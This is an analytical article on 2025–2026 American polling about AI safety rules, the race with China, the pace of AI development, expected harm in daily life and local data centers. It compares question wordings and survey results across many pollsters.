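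Gallup found the same combination in 2025, when 80% said they would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views. This is better evidence than Quinnipiac's because Gallup's question about rules included a drawback on each side.

Wanting both is also reasonable because a country can try to stay ahead without loosening its safety rules. For example, it can slow its rivals down by restricting what it sells to them. In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware.

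Some respondents may have chosen safety because of China. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, a plurality of Americans agreed that Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI would threaten American safety more than rapid AI development at home. A person who thinks this way could tell Quinnipiac that safety comes first and still want American companies to develop AI quickly. Quinnipiac's totals don't separate these people from those who meant the safety of the AI systems themselves.

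### How much people care about the lead

A rating depends heavily on which answers the pollster adds together. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) asked how important it is, "if at all", for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Respondents chose from five answers, and Pew reversed the order for some people so that the first answer would not gain an advantage. The results were 43% for "extremely" or "very" important, 34% for "somewhat" and 22% for "not too" or "not at all".

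It would therefore be correct to report that leadership in AI matters to either 43% or 77% of Americans. Quinnipiac's 69% most likely combines "very" and "somewhat" important, as its 91% for guardrails does. If so, the comparable Pew figure is 77%, and the two polls are fairly close. However, Pew asked about leading the world, while Quinnipiac asked only about being ahead of China.

The phrase "stay ahead" also assumes that the United States is ahead now, but in Pew's survey only 12% thought it was more advanced in AI than China. Another 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% considered the two about equal and 33% were not sure. Some respondents who think China already leads may have heard Quinnipiac's question as one about catching up, while others may have decided that a lead already lost can't be very important. The second reaction would lower the 69%, but neither poll shows how common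 it is.

Groups differ much more on leadership than on safety rules. According to Pew Research Center, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, consider it extremely or very important that the United States leads. So do 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. Men (50%) care more than women (36%), and college graduates (50%) more than people without a degree (39%). An appeal to the race with China would therefore probably work best on older Republican men.

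### The AP-NORC poll from the same week

AP-NORC's interviews ran from 24 to 28 September, ending one day after Quinnipiac's, so the two polls took place amid the same news. Their methods differed, however. Labow reports that AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, online and by telephone, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

AP-NORC did not ask people to pick a winner. Respondents rated how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the approximate shares who called each goal "extremely" or "very" important:

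- About eight in ten said this of keeping AI under human control, and about as many said it of protecting workers.
- Most said it of minimizing environmental harm and of growing the economy.
- About half said it of promoting technological innovation.
- Slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China.

The last figure is close to Pew's 43%, which counts the same two answers. It is much lower than Quinnipiac's 69%, probably mostly because it leaves out people who chose "somewhat important".

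These ratings partly support Quinnipiac's ranking. About 80% of adults rated human control highly and about 50% rated innovation highly, so at least 30% must have rated control highly and innovation lower. These people clearly put control first. But at least another 30% must have rated both goals highly (80 + 50 − 100), and the totals don't show which goal they would sacrifice. Most of them would probably choose safety, since 81% of all adults did in Quinnipiac's forced choice, but the figures don't prove that.

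Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation highly. Republicans were more likely to give high ratings to economic growth and to competition with countries like China, and Democrats were more likely to do so for limiting environmental harm. The party gap would therefore probably have been larger if Quinnipiac had asked people to choose between safety and beating China instead of between safety and innovation.

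The parties also differed on whether AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying it was. Among all adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

### What happens when pollsters name China

The Bloomberg article points out that Quinnipiac's results don't make clear how people rank competition with China against AI safety. Quinnipiac could learn a little more from its existing data by counting how many of the 69% put safety first, but that would only show how they rank safety against innovation.

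A direct test would ask respondents to choose between safety and leading, and state the downside of each. A pollster could ask whether the United States should require safety testing of advanced AI even if China takes the lead, or keep the lead even if companies release systems with less testing. The pollster would reverse the order of the options for half the sample and accept "not sure" as an answer. To measure the effect of mentioning China, the pollster would give a random half of respondents a version that mentions only slower development.

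A Fox News poll found a similar result in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to AI to manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly interviewed 1,001 voters from 12 to 15 December, three-quarters of them by live telephone call and the rest online after a text message. The margin of error was 3 points.

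One of the options mentioned China, and voters still chose caution by about four to one. But they heard about China only as a reason to go fast. Nobody told them that a careful approach would let China win, so they could choose caution and assume that the United States would keep its lead. "Careful" is also a more attractive word than "slow".

Five months later, the same two firms asked 1,002 voters which goal AI regulation should prioritize, this time without mentioning China in the options. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Taking China out of the question made almost no difference to the total. A large effect would probably have been visible because the method was the same, but a small one could be hidden because the December figures are rounded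 and the questions differed in other ways.

The age pattern did change. In May, when the alternative was innovation, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. In December, when the alternative was staying ahead of countries like China, voters under 30 were more inclined to caution and those 65 and over more inclined to speed. This fits Pew's finding that older people care far more about American leadership. Mentioning China may have moved some older voters toward speed, but not younger ones.

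Another possible explanation is that the December question was about pace, while the May question was about the purpose of regulation, and young people may be more worried about pace. In AP-NORC's poll, where the question didn't mention China, people under 30 expressed more concern about the speed of AI than people 60 and over.

### When falling behind is the price

The polling company Change Research described the tradeoff more plainly when it asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead. Swartz, the company's head of product, writes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter rules even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. Swartz gives no percentages for this question, so the majority could be narrow.

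Losing ground to other countries seems to matter more to Republicans. In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party group favored the rules. The 2026 survey asked about regulation even if it meant China would take the lead, and Swartz writes only that more Republicans favored it than opposed it. That wording suggests Republican support had dropped below half, with many undecided. However, the surveys were a year apart, and a Republican administration that opposed strict AI rules was in office throughout, so some Republicans may have been following their party's leaders rather than reacting to the mention of China.

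The 2025 survey also found majority support for maintaining the American lead and for slowing China's AI development. As in Quinnipiac's poll, many people must have wanted both the lead and the rules, but most chose the rules when they had to pick one.

Swartz reports that more than half of respondents still supported regulation when Change Research mentioned losing to China. This makes it less likely that China alone explains the weak support for regulation (43%) in the Napolitan News Service survey. Napolitan's question also presented strict regulation as a risk in its own right. People who want moderate rules could dislike both options, which may be why 23% were unsure.

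Two years earlier, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans about the race. In the June 2024 poll, reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people worried about China had a reason to choose it. Another question offered two ways to use the American advantage. Half of voters chose imposing strict tests and safety limits so that no country could build a powerful AI system, and 23% chose building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Both options assumed American strength, so voters did not have to accept falling behind.

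| Survey | What stood against safety or rules | Safety or rules | Alternative | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Staying at the forefront of AI innovation | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Balara, on Fox News's May 2026 poll | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Balara, on Fox News's December 2025 poll | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | not given |
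| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| TIME, on the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll | Building powerful AI fast to outpace China | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Avoiding strict regulation that might help China lead | 43% | 33% | 23% |

The questions in the third and last rows both mention China, but support for safety or rules differs by nearly 40 points between them. Mentioning China evidently has little effect by itself. Support falls when a pollster presents Chinese leadership as a possible result of regulation, and some of the lost support moves to "not sure" rather than to the other side. President Trump uses this argument when he opposes slowing AI development. Voters who heard it repeatedly in a campaign might answer differently from people who heard it once in a survey.

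### A closer contest in an experiment

The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg also suggests that the preference for safety is less one-sided than the 81% to 14% split implies. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair, so the average chance of being chosen was 50%. Safety had a 12-point advantage across the seven countries, which means proposals favoring safety were chosen about 56% of the time and those favoring innovation about 44%.

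Those figures understate how often safety won a direct contest, because some pairs contained two proposals with the same aim. If the computer assigned the aims at random, that happened in half the pairs, and each proposal there had a 50% chance on average. Writing *w* for the share of direct contests that safety won,

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × *w* = 56%

which gives *w* = 62%. Safety therefore beat innovation by roughly 62% to 38%. The United States was among the three countries with the strongest preference for safety, together with Germany and the United Kingdom, so the American result would be somewhat more lopsided.

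Several features of the experiment could make its result closer to an even split than Quinnipiac's. Before choosing, respondents read a balanced description of AI's benefits and risks, so they had seen concrete advantages of innovation. They also had to consider who would be in charge and whether the rules would be national or international, and some chose mainly on that basis. People who click through an online survey without reading would also push the result toward 50%.

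The researchers ran the experiment separately for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and respondents across the seven countries preferred safety to innovation about equally strongly in all three. Warfare is the most relevant here, because falling behind a rival is most dangerous in military technology. However, the proposals never mentioned a particular rival, so respondents did not have to imagine China with better weapons.

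Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but so slightly that chance could explain it. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. Politicians who mostly talk to such people could underestimate how much other voters value safety.

### Jobs, medicine and agreements with other countries

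Losing the lead to China would harm the country, but most people would not notice it in their own lives right away, while a delayed medical treatment would be more personal. The questions about China don't measure whether someone with a sick parent would accept a two-year delay in a new drug for the sake of safer AI. Support for safety could fall further if pollsters asked about that than it does when they mention China.

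Arguments about jobs might have less effect, or even the opposite one. An opponent of AI rules can argue that they would prevent new jobs in the country, but many Americans see AI as the threat to employment. In AP-NORC's poll, about as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Slower development would benefit people like the Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving trucks to run on the interstate day and night.

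The choice between safety and leading in innovation also changes if China and other countries slow down too, but Americans are divided on how much to cooperate. In Fox News's May poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. The AI Policy Institute found more support for coordination in June, 55% to 26%, but it asked about coordinating with allies. An agreement that removed the fear of falling behind would have to include China, and many of the Republicans who care most about the lead would rather act alone.

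## Stop, slow down or carry on: the question about pace

Quinnipiac asked respondents which of four options came closest to their own thinking about what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down. The two answers sum to 77%, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

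Slowing down led stopping by 17 points, and the margin of error on that lead is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the order. Neither answer had a clear majority. Bloomberg combined them in a report in Claims Journal, writing that nearly eight in ten favored "slowing or stopping AI development altogether". The sum is right, but it combines the 47% of adults who want companies to slow down with the 30% who want them to stop, and neither policy would give both groups what they asked for. Most people who chose stopping would presumably prefer a slowdown to no change, in which case 77% want at least a slowdown.

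The question was about what companies should do, not what the government should make them do. Someone who opposes any new law can still think companies should slow down voluntarily, so the 77% doesn't measure support for a legal limit on the pace of AI.

### A pause with a condition

Under the first option, companies would pause until the safety of powerful systems "can be evaluated". Read literally, that is a fairly easy condition to meet, because it requires only that someone be able to test the systems, whether or not they pass. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has itself called for a pause, used a stricter condition in its survey, which described an immediate pause until safety is proven.

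Few people will have considered this distinction during a phone call. The length of the pause they imagined probably depended on what they believed about testing. AI companies already test their models before release, so a respondent who trusts those tests might expect a pause of a few weeks, while one who thinks nobody understands these systems might expect many years. The option's wording also leaves out who would decide when the pause ends.

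The option to stop applies only to the development of powerful systems. People could keep using the AI they have, and companies could keep building less powerful models. Bloomberg's phrase "stopping AI development altogether" leaves out both the condition and the word "powerful".

### How the list shapes the answer

People who choose from a list often avoid the extremes, because a moderate answer is easier to defend to an interviewer and suits those who have no firm view. Stopping is the most restrictive possible answer to a question about pace, and slowing down is closer to the middle. Some of the 47% who chose slowing down probably did so for that reason. The order of the options can matter too, because people listening on the phone tend to remember the last ones best. Quinnipiac's release lists stopping first, and if the interviewers always read the options in that order, stopping may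 have lost a little support.

Support for a ban can fall sharply when a poll lists other options. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, a ban on more powerful AI lost most of its support when safety standards were the alternative. Support for banning local data centers also fell, from 57% to 38%, when voters could choose standards instead.

The Future of Life Institute's survey let people support both a pause and a slowdown. Just under two-thirds of adults supported the immediate pause, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Those shares add up to far more than 100%, so over a third of adults must have supported both. In Quinnipiac's poll, people with both views had to pick one, which is probably the main reason only 30% chose stopping.

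If opinion was the same in both surveys, nearly half of the people who didn't choose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll would have supported a pause if asked about it separately. The estimate is rough because the wording differed and because some people agree with any proposal. Still, many more Americans would probably accept a pause than the 30% who prefer it to the other options.

### Slower, but not stopped

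CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac also found that slowing down was more popular than stopping, but "not stop it" would be a poor summary of its poll because almost a third of adults wanted companies to stop for a time.

CBS News also found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and worried about jobs, with more pessimism than optimism overall. This combination gives people a reason to prefer slowing down to a complete stop, since someone who fears losing a job to AI may also hope that it will lead to a new treatment.

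Other pollsters have asked about slowing down without offering a pause:

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Develop AI quickly even at the price of mistakes, or more slowly | 23% quickly; most of the rest slower |
| Public Citizen, on an August 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute | Preference about the speed of development | 72% slower |
| Public Citizen, on Ipsos's March 2026 survey | Whether AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree |
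| Verasight, January 2024 | Speed up or slow down, with an argument for each | 47% slow down; 24% speed up; 29% neither |

The first row comes from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). Its question didn't mention the current pace, so people happy with that pace had to choose between speed with mistakes and slower development. The second and third rows come from Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that collects polls favorable to AI regulation, so its memo may leave out less favorable ones.

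The lowest figure is in Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*. Respondents read that AI could improve lives and make economies richer, read the safety case for slowing down, and had the option of taking neither side. Only 24% fully favored a slowdown, about half of those on that side. Verasight's figure is 25 points lower than the one from August 2023. The passage of time can't easily explain that gap, though opinion may have changed since January 2024. The argument for speed and the neutral option probably explain more of it. Even in this poll, twice as many people wanted to slow down as to speed up.

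Older voters leaned toward speed in the December 2025 Fox News poll that Balara reported, but not in the Axios poll, which gave faster breakthroughs rather than China as the reason for speed. In that poll, 91% of baby boomers favored slower AI, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. Older people evidently don't favor speed in general, which makes it more likely that the mention of China influenced them in the Fox News poll.

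### What company leaders meant by slowing down

On 12 September, twelve days before Quinnipiac began its interviews, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, a New York Times article (Isaac, 2026), reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has been spending heavily on AI, quickly agreed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

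A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* describes his resignation and President Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

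In the slowdown Amodei had in mind, companies would improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. "Progress will still seem fast", he wrote. A respondent who had followed the story could therefore choose "slow down" and still expect better models every year.

Other respondents probably thought of AI in their own lives, such as software their employer had introduced or a data center planned nearby. Amodei's kind of slowdown might do little for them, because an employer can replace workers with existing AI systems even if the next model arrives a year late. A third group may have wanted time for the government to write rules. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe this as a purpose of the executives' calls.

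Quinnipiac asked only about companies in the United States. Some respondents may have assumed that Chinese companies would slow down too, since Amodei had called for global cooperation. Others may have assumed that they wouldn't and still wanted American companies to slow down. The executives' agreement didn't settle how a slowdown would work. Within four days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement in the industry over a coordinated slowdown.

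The executives' calls may have changed some answers, but they can't have created the preference for slower development, which appears in polls going back to 2023. Some people may have found the danger more believable when the companies warned of it. But 74% of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and some of them may have suspected a publicity stunt. Trump's opposition could have moved some of his supporters away from a slowdown.

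The calls may have had more influence on whether people chose slowing or stopping. The executives asked for a slower pace, not a halt, so "slow down" was the phrase people had heard most often that month. Quinnipiac would have needed to ask the same question before 12 September to measure the effect.

### Thinking AI is too fast and wanting to slow it down

People can have a view on how fast AI is advancing without supporting any policy to change its pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In late September, AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as Labow reported.

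The two results show no sign that the summer's security incidents made more people think AI was moving too fast. However, almost everyone in AP-NORC's survey gave one of the three judgments, while many in Pew's said they were not sure. Among people who gave a judgment, 75% said "too fast" in February and 65% did in September. Some of that difference may come from undecided people who chose "about right" in AP-NORC's survey because they had no clear way to say they were unsure.

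Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps for fear that China would take the lead or that careful companies would slow down while reckless ones didn't. Someone else may think the pace has been fine so far but want companies to slow down before their systems become more powerful.

The second combination could help explain why Quinnipiac's 77% is 13 points higher than AP-NORC's 64%, although the two surveys were done in the same week. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The answer choices could also have contributed, because AP-NORC gave critics of the current pace one answer, "too fast", while Quinnipiac gave them a mild option and a strong one. Using interviewers may also have mattered, since Quinnipiac's respondents all spoke to a person and many of AP-NORC's answered online.

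In March, a slight majority told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, though some of them may have welcomed that.

### The 77% and the 86%

In its question about pace, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether companies should slow down at all, while the question behind the 86% presented slower development as a possible side effect of safety standards.

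As with safety and China, the totals set a minimum for the overlap:

minimum who gave both answers = 86 + 77 − 100 = 63%

At least 63% of adults both support the standards and want companies to slow down or stop. That is at least 73% of the standards' supporters (63 / 86). Only the remaining supporters, between 9% and 23% of all adults, could have been accepting a slowdown they didn't want.

Some people may also want a slowdown without the standards. They make up at most 14% of adults, the share who opposed the standards or gave no answer. They may doubt that any standard would work, or trust companies to slow down on their own more than they trust an outside body.

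The 9-point difference between the two results is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is between 2 and 4 points, depending on how the answers overlap. But it doesn't show that standards are 9 points more popular than a slowdown, because the standards question described a single proposal and the pace question offered four options. If Quinnipiac had asked whether people supported or opposed a slowdown, the result could have been higher or lower than 77%.

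A company with enough staff and computing power might meet every independent safety standard and still release new models as quickly as before. Such standards would satisfy the proposal that 86% supported, but most of those supporters also told Quinnipiac that they wanted companies to slow down or stop.

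## Harm in daily life and data centers nearby: the questions asked before

Quinnipiac had asked two of its September questions before, so the answers show how opinion changed. One is whether AI will do more good or more harm in "your day-to-day life". The other is whether people would support or oppose building an AI data center in their community. Data centers house the computers that train and run AI systems, and large ones use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water.

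| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion on daily life | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| Oppose an AI data center in the community | not asked | 65% | 72% |

### A jump, then little change

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults expecting more harm from AI in daily life rose by 11 points. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,562 adults in the earlier survey. The rise is more than twice the margin of error on the change, which is about 4.6 points including the design effect, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Quinnipiac's new political weights could account for only a small part of the rise.

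The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, which could be chance. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, which matches most of the growth in pessimism. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so nobody can tell who changed their mind. But among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, so the increase is not just due to more people having an opinion.

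The order of the questions may have contributed a little to the rise. In April 2025, interviewers asked about daily life right after asking how often people used tools such as ChatGPT and for what. In March 2026, they had already asked how excited and how concerned people were about AI. Someone who has just expressed concern may be quicker to predict harm. But everyone was asked in the same order, and the rise was much larger in some groups than in others.

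From March to September 2026, the share expecting more harm fell from 55% to 53%. The Quinnipiac University Poll called this "little changed", and chance could easily explain it. The real change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. Hugging Face was hacked and industry leaders issued their warnings in those six months, but neither seems to have made people much gloomier about their own lives. AI agents breaking into a company's computers may frighten people without changing what they expect at work or at home.

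### Better-off people became more pessimistic

Quinnipiac's detailed tables show who changed between the first two polls.

| Group | More harm, April 2025 | More harm, March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $50,000 | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 46% | 55% | +9 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 37% | 55% | +18 |
| Over $200,000 | 30% | 41% | +11 |
| Blue-collar workers | 54% | 59% | +5 |
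| White-collar workers | 36% | 50% | +14 |
| Gen Z (born 1997 or later) | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 42% | 57% | +15 |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 51% | 58% | +7 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 43% | 48% | +5 |

For a group that makes up a fifth of each sample, the change has a margin of error of about 10 points. So the rises among white-collar workers and people earning $100,000 to $200,000 are probably real, but the table isn't enough to establish that Gen X changed more than baby boomers did.

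In April 2025, people in the poorest households were about twice as likely as those in the richest to expect AI to do more harm than good. By March 2026 that share had barely changed in the poorest group, but it had risen to nearly the same level in the two middle income groups. It also rose 15 points among college graduates, compared with 10 among people without a degree. These results only partly confirm one another, because graduates, white-collar workers and people with high incomes are often the same people.

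One possible reason is that well-paid office workers encountered AI more at work. In March, 49% of white-collar workers used it in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. Another is that groups with few pessimists had more people who could become pessimistic.

The gap between generations also narrowed. Baby boomers were the most pessimistic generation in April 2025, about 10 points ahead of the younger ones. By March 2026, the four generations born since 1946 were within 6 points of each other. Among Gen Z, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 47% to 42% in the first poll, but pessimists led by 55% to 36% in the second.

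People who said they knew a great deal about AI also became more pessimistic about it. In April 2025, 58% of them expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected the reverse. In March 2026 the figures were 40% and 54%, about the same as for everyone else. The group is small, roughly one adult in eight, but a 23-point rise in the share expecting more harm is unlikely to be due to chance. The change is also evidence against the idea that people will worry less about AI once they understand it better, though people's own estimates of their knowledge may be unreliable.

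### Jobs, schools and health care

Expectations about employment worsened even more than those about daily life. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 70% of respondents in March 2026 thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities, up from 61%. Many of its members are looking for their first job or have just started one, so fewer openings would hurt them most.

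People worry much less about their own jobs. In March, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% the year before. That rise is also larger than chance would usually produce. But 69% were still not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Fear of losing one's own job can't be the main reason people expect harm in daily life. White-collar workers were more worried about their jobs than blue-collar workers (32% versus 22%), yet fewer of them expected AI to do more harm than good (50% versus 59%). Blue-collar workers may be thinking of their children's prospects, their bills or a general loss of control. Quinnipiac didn't ask people why they expected harm, and its published tables don't break down the daily-life answers by people's expectations for jobs.

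The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. In the first poll, 83% were already very or somewhat concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves. Even Gen Z, the generation most likely to have used AI for school or work projects, was as negative about AI's effect on education as everyone else.

Opinion in March was most evenly divided on health care, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm and 43% more good. The April 2025 results look far better, with 24% expecting more harm and 59% more good, but that poll asked about "medical advances" instead of "health care". An advance is good by definition, while health care includes waiting rooms and insurance companies. In the same 2025 poll, 71% were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. Quinnipiac rightly leaves this comparison out of its trend tables.

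The March answers on health care also differed by income. Two-thirds of people with household incomes over $200,000 expected AI to do more good there, compared with a third of those under $50,000. Respondents agreed much more about using AI to read medical scans. Even if an AI tool had proven more accurate than a human, 81% would want a combination of the two, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone.

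### More use, but no more trust

Pessimism grew while more people used AI. The share who had used it to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, to analyze data from 17% to 27%, and to create images from 16% to 24%. Some of this growth may come from a change in the questionnaire. In 2025, people who said they never used tools like ChatGPT didn't hear the list of activities. In 2026 everyone did, which may have reminded some people of a time they had used AI. This change probably accounts for only a small part of the 14-point rise in research use.

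In April 2025, 74% of people who used AI tools very often expected AI to do more good than harm in daily life, compared with 20% of those who never used them. If using AI had caused that optimism, wider use should have raised the national figure, but the figure stayed level or fell. More likely, people who already liked the technology adopted it first, and later users were more doubtful. Some of these later users may have started because an employer or a teacher expected them to.

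In both polls, about one in five adults thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Since 51% had used AI for research by March, at least 30% of adults had done so without trusting it that much. Chetan Jaiswal, a computing professor at Quinnipiac, called the contrast between use and trust a striking contradiction. A year earlier, Brian O'Neill had described similar figures as healthy skepticism. O'Neill's view seems more convincing, because a person can find a tool useful and still check what it produces.

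The share of people who said AI currently affected their day-to-day life a lot also did not rise. It was 21% in both polls. The question about harm concerns what AI will do, so the answers are mostly forecasts, and the 55% who expect more harm have not necessarily suffered any yet.

### Good for me, bad for society

An October survey shows how much that distinction can matter. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll by ABC, the Washington Post and the survey company Ipsos, conducted on an Ipsos panel. In the poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, while 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

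The 49% is close to Quinnipiac's 53%, but the 50% is far above Quinnipiac's 34%. This is partly because 13% gave Quinnipiac no opinion, while almost everyone in the ABC poll picked a side. If all of Quinnipiac's undecided adults had chosen the positive answer, its share would have reached 47%. The questions also use different verbs, and a person who enjoys using a chatbot today can say that AI is good for them and still expect it to do more harm in the future.

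In the ABC poll, 15% called AI extremely bad for them, and 3% called it extremely good. People also saw its risks as more likely than its benefits. While 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it, only 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier.

The gap between people's answers about society and about themselves resembles the gap between their answers about jobs in general and about their own jobs. People get their impressions of the country largely from the news, which reports more disasters than small conveniences. But they may also be right about both society and themselves. A tool can save each worker an hour a day and still leave employers needing fewer workers.

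In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. Republicans were the only party group in which more people called AI good for society (51%) than bad (47%).

Other pollsters ask people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% were more concerned than excited. In September, NBC News (2026) reported that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited. Pew has long included a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which many people choose, so the 18-point gap between the two polls should not be read as a rise over the summer. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

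Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, provides a more useful check on the trend because it repeated its own questions. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that AI's favorability fell sharply between December 2025 and September 2026, although views remained mixed. Quinnipiac found no clear change from March to September. Both findings can be right if most of the drop came before the end of March, or if people's general impression of AI worsened while their expectations for their own lives did not.

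### Opposition to a local data center

The 7-point rise in opposition to a local data center between March and September is probably real, though its true size could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The political weights matter more here than for the question about harm in daily life because the parties are further apart, with 78% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans opposed in March. If Quinnipiac introduced the weights between these two polls, they could have moved the result by about a point in either direction, but the rise would still be hard to explain by chance.

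Quinnipiac found a similar increase in Pennsylvania, where it polled registered voters in February and July. Opposition rose from 68% to 74% and support fell from 20% to 16%, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *74% of PA Voters Say "Not in My Backyard" to Data Centers* (2026). The headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *44% of Voters Say They Are Financially Worse Off* (2026) also mentions the higher opposition. Marcellus Drilling News covers the natural gas industry, which hopes to sell fuel for the data centers' electricity, so it had no reason to exaggerate opposition to them. Boudreau also reports a jump in opposition to local data centers since December.

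Comparing different pollsters' results would give a misleading picture of the trend.

| Survey | What people were asked about | Oppose | Support | Neither or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | An AI data center in their community | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Gallup, published May 2026 | An AI data center in their local area | about 70% | not given | not given |
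| Quinnipiac University Poll, July 2026, Pennsylvania voters | An AI data center in their community | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| UMass Poll, published September 2026 | An AI data center in their local community | 65% | 11% | about 24% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | An AI data center in their community | 72% | not given | not given |
| ABC News, October 2026 | New data centers in the United States | about two-thirds | not given | not given |

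The Gallup figure comes from Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst figures come from UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). The UMass survey let its 1,000 respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and about a quarter did. Among those who took a side, 86% were opposed. The difference between the two polls is therefore not good evidence that opposition fell between May and September.

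That middle answer seems to have attracted supporters in particular. Support was 11% in the UMass survey and 24% in Quinnipiac's March poll, while opposition was 65% in both. Some of that difference could be a real loss of support between March and September. Opponents feel more strongly than supporters. Nearly half of UMass's respondents were strongly opposed and 5% strongly in favor, and Gallup also found 48% strongly opposed.

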